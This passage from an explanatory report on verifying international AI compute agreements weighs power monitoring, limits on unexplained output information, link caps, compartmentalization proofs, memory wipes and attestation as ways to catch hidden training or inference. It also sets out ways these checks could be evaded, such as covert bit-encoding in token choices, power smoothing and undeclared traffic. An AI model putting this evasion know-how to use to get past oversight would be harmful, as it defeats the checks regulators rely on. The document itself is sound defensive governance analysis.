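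Kimpson and colleagues tested this idea on simulated power traces. A program that follows the cycle as its speed drifts detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of honest five-minute windows. The meter needed to take only two readings a second. Kimpson and colleagues drew on published measurements to simulate training, but they devised the inference part of the simulation themselves and have not checked it against real traces.

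The best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each training step. It hid up to 73% of the five-minute windows without slowing the chips, but in small real training runs the model needed 93% more computation to learn as much. Combining the windows over a simulated day exposed 87% of the runs disguised this way. Longer monitoring might not catch the rest, because for 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence did not build up over time.

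Honest work can produce a similar rhythm in power draw. Kimpson and colleagues give the example of servers that process large batches of prompts in step. Measurements taken further from the chips are even less informative. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that 10,000 H100-class chips draw about 10 megawatts, and that an electricity company cannot tell from the size of such a load that it is for AI.

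A company could also use batteries to smooth out the cycle before it reaches the meter. Operators may install them anyway to protect the electricity grid, so having them would not prove that the company meant to cheat. The regulator could place a meter between the batteries and the accelerators, or on the batteries themselves, which have to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the racks, the meters have to go there too.

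## Ruling out undeclared work

Suppose the company with 5,000 accelerators passes every replay, so each recorded answer came from the approved model. If this work occupies the chips for 18 hours a day, they are free for the other six. Those six hours provide as much computing time as 1,250 chips running all day, and the company could use them to train a new model without falsifying any record. As noted earlier, neither sampling more answers nor reading a power meter would rule this out.

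The regulator could try to show that the chips had no capacity left for a hidden job, or it could accept that such a job might run and stop the results from leaving the building. Cankaya and colleagues chose the second goal for their gateway. This is easier because the regulator only has to control a limited number of cables, rather than everything that happens on thousands of chips. But a hidden job can be worth running even if very little of its output leaves the building.

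### Unexplained information

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 workshop paper by James Petrie and Yannick Mühlhäuser, proposes a way to limit how much information from a hidden job can leave the company's servers. All traffic to and from the servers passes through a device called a verifier interlock, which records hashes of the encrypted data. The regulator occasionally picks a recorded output at random, and the company must show that an allowed computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. A token can carry information from a hidden job only to the extent that the approved model and the inputs do not determine it.

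The unexplained information in a token is

−log₂ *q* bits,

where *q* is the probability that the allowed computation gives to that token. A token with probability 1 has no unexplained information, one with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits. The bits for all the tokens in an answer add up.

Take the answer "The sky is blue". The replay uses the recorded seed, so rounding is the only source of doubt.

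| Token | Probability in the replay | Unexplained bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| sky | 0.99 | 0.014 |
| is | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| blue | 0.5 | 1 |

The total is about 1.02 bits. Nearly all of it comes from the last token, where "blue" and "grey" had almost the same score and rounding could have determined which was chosen. A company that controlled this choice could send one bit by writing "blue" for 1 and "grey" for 0. If the last token were "loud", which has a probability of 1/1,024, the total would be about 10 bits and the regulator would have reason to investigate.

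This total limits the size of any hidden message, however the company encodes it. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so at most 2ᵏ answers can have a probability of 2⁻ᵏ or more. A company that keeps each answer within 10 bits therefore has at most 1,024 answers to choose from, and its choice conveys at most 10 bits.

The limit applies only to answers that the regulator might check. Suppose the company ignores it and fills some 500-token answers entirely with hidden data, at about 8,000 bits each. Sending 1 MB would take 1,000 such answers. If the regulator checks one answer in 10,000, it has about a 10% chance of finding any of them. It would have to check about 0.3% of all answers to raise that chance to 95%. Sending 1 TB would take a billion false answers, and the regulator would almost certainly find some even if it checked only one in 10,000.

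The limit is also looser when outputs are harder to predict. Rinberg and colleagues reported a 200-fold slowdown, but *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) finds that specially designed prompts can reduce it to between 60-fold and 118-fold. The paper warns that Petrie and Mühlhäuser's design has the same weakness.

Petrie and Mühlhäuser describe three ways to keep the recomputation confidential. The company's computers could run it inside an enclosure that the regulator controls, the regulator's computers could run it inside an enclosure that the company controls, or the company could supply a zero-knowledge proof. They also sketch a plan for a prototype.

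### What a small leak can carry

Suppose these checks and the gateway's other defences limit the total leak from the building to 100 bits per second. Sending a 1 TB model would take about 2,500 years, but the company could still send about 8.6 million bits, or 1 MB, every day. This is roughly the text of two novels, and the company could send more with compression. The last column below uses 5,000 bits per second, close to the level that MIRI would tolerate.

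| Result of hidden work | Assumed size | Time at 100 bits per second | Time at 5,000 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-page report | 30 kB | 40 minutes | 48 seconds |
| Program code | 1 MB | 22 hours | 27 minutes |
| Small LoRA addition to a model | 50 MB | 46 days | 22 hours |
| Large model | 1 TB | 2,500 years | 51 years |

How much leakage is acceptable depends on the agreement. A leak of 100 bits per second would be acceptable under an agreement that only aims to stop new large models from spreading beyond monitored buildings. Rinberg and colleagues similarly note that a model that leaks out over months or years may have lost its value by the time a thief has all of it.

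An agreement that bans the training itself needs further checks. The company could train a model in secret and use it inside the building, for example to search for better training methods. The search might take months of computing, but a description of the best method would fit in a few pages. Someone could even read it on a screen inside the building and remember it.

Agreements about how companies use AI are even harder to protect. Cankaya suggests that rival states might require approval for every AI system before use, including internal use, or ban certain uses, such as covert influence campaigns. An output of 1 MB a day is enough for about 5,000 posts of 200 characters each. Cankaya considers the secret use of an approved model for a banned purpose the hardest violation to detect, and leaves open how much covert activity would matter.

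The company could also carry the results out later. It might hide a model on a discarded drive, or keep the model until the agreement ended and the regulator removed its taps. So the regulator would need to wipe or destroy every drive before the drive left the site, and wipe all the memory before monitoring stopped.

### Limiting the links between groups of chips

A limit on leaks does not stop hidden training, so a regulator might also restrict the communication that training needs. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Diana Sarbakysh and Art Moskvin measured the traffic between two connected servers, each with two Nvidia A100s.

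| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two small language models | 1–3 GB per second |
| Training with DiLoCo | Bursts of 150–200 MB per second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kB per second |
| Answering text requests | About 10 kB per second |

All the inference jobs stayed below the proposed traffic threshold of 1 MB per second except while loading a model. With DiLoCo, a training method designed to reduce communication, two servers each trained alone for 500 steps before combining their results. This cut the total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the monitor still detected the training.

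A hard cap would slow DiLoCo down but not prevent it. Ordinary training moved its 10 TB in around 80 minutes, at about 2 GB per second. Sending DiLoCo's 100 GB at 1 MB per second would take about 28 hours, making the run roughly 20 times as long. Larger models have more to exchange, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect reasonable limits to slow large-scale training about 100-fold.

The monitor was a program on the company's own servers, and the paper calls it trivially spoofable. A device on the cable would be harder to spoof, but it would not detect training that stays inside one group of chips. The paper's tests did not cover LoRA or reinforcement learning.

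Reinforcement learning may be the bigger gap. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an online essay based on about a week of research, points out that much of this training consists of inference, because the model attempts a task many times and the company scores the attempts. A company could generate the attempts on the 95% of its computing power that is under verification and secretly do the rest of the training on the other 5%. Every recorded answer would be genuine and could leave through the gateway as an ordinary output. To detect this, the regulator would have to examine what the requests were for or find the hidden chips.

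*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from the company Lucid Computing, adds two restrictions to the link limit. Each group of chips, or pod, would have only enough memory to run the largest permitted model efficiently. A router would send each request to a randomly chosen pod, so that pods could not pass intermediate results to a particular partner. The brief estimates that training a model ten times larger than today's frontier models would take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours. The estimate is rough because it comes from an AI-generated analysis, and the company has not yet built the system or tried to attack it. Lucid Computing accepts that replay gives stronger assurance, especially against training smaller models.

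None of these restrictions does much against hidden inference, because answering a request already fits inside one pod.

### Compartmentalized work

Link limits depend on how much today's training methods communicate. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 workshop paper, looks for a difference between training and inference that would still hold under new methods. The paper calls a workload compartmentalized if it divides into separate jobs that each need only a small input and a limited amount of computation. All the jobs start from the same frozen copy of the model and its code.

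Anyone with the frozen files and a request can reproduce the answer, and even a very long request of a million tokens takes up only about 2 MB. A training run on a trillion tokens needs a million times as much input. The company could present each training step as a separate job, but each job's input would then include the weights and other data left by the previous step. For a model with a trillion parameters, these take up about 8 to 16 TB, millions of times more than the long request.

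The regulator can test this without learning the model's design. It picks a recorded output and has the company load the frozen files and the matching input onto an isolated machine with limited computing power. If the machine reproduces the output, the hashes match. The regulator checks the hashes and limits but does not need to read the code. The paper argues that a data centre could not pass these tests while doing a frontier training run, even with a training algorithm designed to pass them.

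This works only if the frozen files don't change. If the company could replace them every day, each new version could contain another day's training, so the regulator would have to ask where each version came from. Limits high enough to allow long videos might also let a small LoRA update through. A forbidden model can answer requests in compartments just as an approved one does, so the test rules out hidden inference only if the regulator also checks which model the frozen files contain.

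### Accounting for arithmetic, memory and time

The regulator can also try to account for everything the chips could have done, which Cankaya calls resource accounting. The regulator uses the recorded traffic and replays to estimate how much of the hardware the declared work occupied, then compares this with the number of tokens or gradients the hardware produced. Cankaya reports that others are working on the method but have not yet published results.

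**Arithmetic.** Take the earlier unit of 256 GPUs, in which 208 GPUs generated about 385,000 tokens a second. DeepSeek's model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and each parameter takes about two operations:

385,000 × 2 × 37 billion ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

At their peak, 208 H100s can do about 2.1 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so generating these tokens uses only about 14% of that capacity, or somewhat more with long texts. Even when busy, the chips spend much of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. A hidden training job could use some of the idle arithmetic capacity, because training reuses each weight many times. Counting operations therefore leaves a large gap between declared work and peak capacity, even in an honest cluster.

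The regulator knows how much memory the approved model needs, and can work out how much the recorded requests needed for their KV cache. Testing the rest of the memory with random filler, as described earlier, exposes a second model or the data that training leaves behind. It doesn't expose secret use of the approved model, because that model is supposed to be in memory.

*Notes on software based compute usage verification* suggests occupying the machine's time as well. The regulator would fill the memory with values that take a long time to compute, and keep asking for results that depend on all of them. A machine that had discarded some of the values could not recompute them in time to answer. This would show that a machine claimed to be idle really is idle. The method for a machine doing useful work relies on cryptography that is far too slow in practice. The author thinks the notes probably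 contain major errors, and mentions a simpler alternative, which is for American and Chinese technicians to set up the chips together in a shared data centre.

The regulator can measure how long a forward pass takes at each batch size and add up the time for all declared passes. Suppose a company declares 2 million passes a day for one pod. At 40 milliseconds each, they take 22.2 hours and leave 1.8 hours unexplained. If the company has faster software that needs only 30 milliseconds per pass, they take 16.7 hours and leave 7.3 hours unexplained. The company has an incentive to hide how fast its software is, so the regulator has to work out the fastest possible speed itself. Exact replay would help by revealing which kernels and batch sizes the company really used.

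| Method | Against hidden training | Against hidden inference |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on unexplained information | Keeps large models inside, but does not stop training | Limits the results to small amounts of text |
| Link limits | Slow training that spans several groups of chips | Little effect |
| Compartmentalization | Meant to exclude large training runs | No effect unless the frozen model must be an approved one |
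| Arithmetic account | Leaves a large gap | Leaves a large gap |
| Memory account | Can expose the stored training data and weights | Can expose a second model, but not secret use of the approved one |
| Time account | Can expose missing hours if the top speed is known | The same |

### A declared inference cluster

In the opening example, the company could divide its 5,000 accelerators into about 20 pods of up to 256. It declares that all of them only answer requests with the approved model. A combined system might work like this:

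1. Inspectors count the accelerators, check the cables and remove the solid-state drives from the pods.
2. The regulator fills each pod's memory with random data and tests it. The company then loads the approved model through a network tap.
3. The pods have no direct links to one another. All their traffic passes through gateways, which hash it and cap it at 1 Gb per second for each pod. The answers from a full pod need about 0.77 Gb per second.
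4. Each month the regulator replays 3,000 answers, adds up their unexplained information, and compares the declared passes with the hours available.
5. Each week the regulator wipes the memory again, and the company reloads the approved model.

Suppose the company tries to train a new model in secret. It cannot spread the training over several pods without sending undeclared data through the gateways, so it uses only one pod. The weekly wipe then destroys its progress, because a leak of 100 bits per second is far too slow to save the weights elsewhere. In a week, 256 H100s at their peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second can do at most

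256 × 10¹⁵ × 604,800 ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ operations.

This is about 1.6% of the run that Shavit's inspectors were looking for, and the pod could not answer any requests during that week. So the system can limit hidden training to small runs even if the regulator cannot detect them. A monthly wipe would allow runs about four times as large.

Hidden inference is harder to exclude. An employee could send the approved model a forbidden request disguised as an ordinary one, and the pod could process it in the same batch as declared requests. The memory would contain nothing suspicious. The regulator would have to detect the extra request from its effect on the rounding in a sampled batch, or from a few minutes missing in the time account. If it missed both signs, the only remaining safeguard would be the gateway, which would limit the results to about 1 MB a day.

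A company that wanted to run a large hidden job for months and get the results out would have to defeat several checks at once:

| Check | What the company would need |
|---|---|
| Gateways | A way out that bypasses them, or false answers that never turn up in the sample |
| Replay | Declared batches that still match although the chips did other work |
| Memory wipes | A place to keep the hidden model during each test |
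| Time account | Software that runs faster than the regulator thinks possible |
| Power meter | Hidden work that fits within the uncertainty of the readings |
| Attestation | A stolen signing key, or approved software that can run the hidden job |

### Failures with a common cause

Multiplying the chances of escaping each check understates the risk if a single failure could defeat them all. If four checks each miss a hidden job 10% of the time, and the misses are independent, the job escapes all four once in 10,000 attempts. If there is also a 5% chance that the company has a secret way in and out of the building, and this defeats all four checks, the job escapes about 5% of the time, or 500 times as often.

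Several failures would affect more than one check:

- A hidden cable could carry results around the gateway and also fetch missing data during a memory test. Private access to the machines would make it easier to extract attestation keys too.
- Undeclared chips or memory inside the building would make the memory and time accounts wrong together.
- If the company could predict the regulator's random numbers, it could prepare for the sampled replays, memory challenges and inspections.
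- An error in the regulator's model of the accelerator could mislead both exact replay and the time account.
- A chip vendor that helped the company could falsify every signed record, including attestation reports, clock readings and activity counters.

The regulator therefore gains most from adding a check that fails for different reasons than the existing ones. For example, a memory test or a power meter adds more than a second tap from the same factory as the first. All of these checks still depend on guarding the building, so the regulator should estimate the probability of a physical security breach separately rather than multiply it with the probabilities that each check fails.

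### What attestation adds

Attestation can fill some of the gaps between these checks. The regulator replays only 3,000 answers a month, but if 5,000 accelerators each sent a signed report every hour, they would produce 3.6 million reports in 30 days. Checking a signature takes far less computation than replaying an answer. Each report would show which firmware the chip started with, so the regulator could learn within an hour if the company restarted a chip with different firmware.

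Signed records can also tie work to particular chips. A tap shows which pod an answer came from, but not which accelerators inside the pod produced it. The company could claim that a job used 200 chips when it needed only 150, and use the other 50 for something else. If each chip signed a workload certificate, as Baker and colleagues propose, the regulator could account for each accelerator's time. The signatures would also make it harder to swap an inspected chip for another. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that could also report their location, which would help a regulator confirm that they are still in the declared building.

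Attestation adds a second source of evidence that the company has to falsify in a different way. It would have to reroute a cable to change what the tap records, and steal a signing key to forge a valid signature. If it did only one of these, the two records would disagree. This benefit is smaller if the same people can reach both the cables and the chips. The check also requires the company to keep the monitored links readable, as discussed earlier.

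Without attestation, the regulator in this example could still hash the traffic, replay answers and wipe the memory, but it would lose the hourly reports and the link between records and individual chips. A company without the skill to attack its own hardware would also find it easier to cheat. Rival states would lose less, because they already have reason to doubt each other's signatures.

Removing the outside checks would be much more serious, because one stolen key could then be enough to support a false declaration. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* points out that a network cable has limited capacity even when security protocols fail. At the 1 Gb per second cap in this example, a pod would need more than two hours to send out a 1 TB model, even if the company had forged every attestation report.
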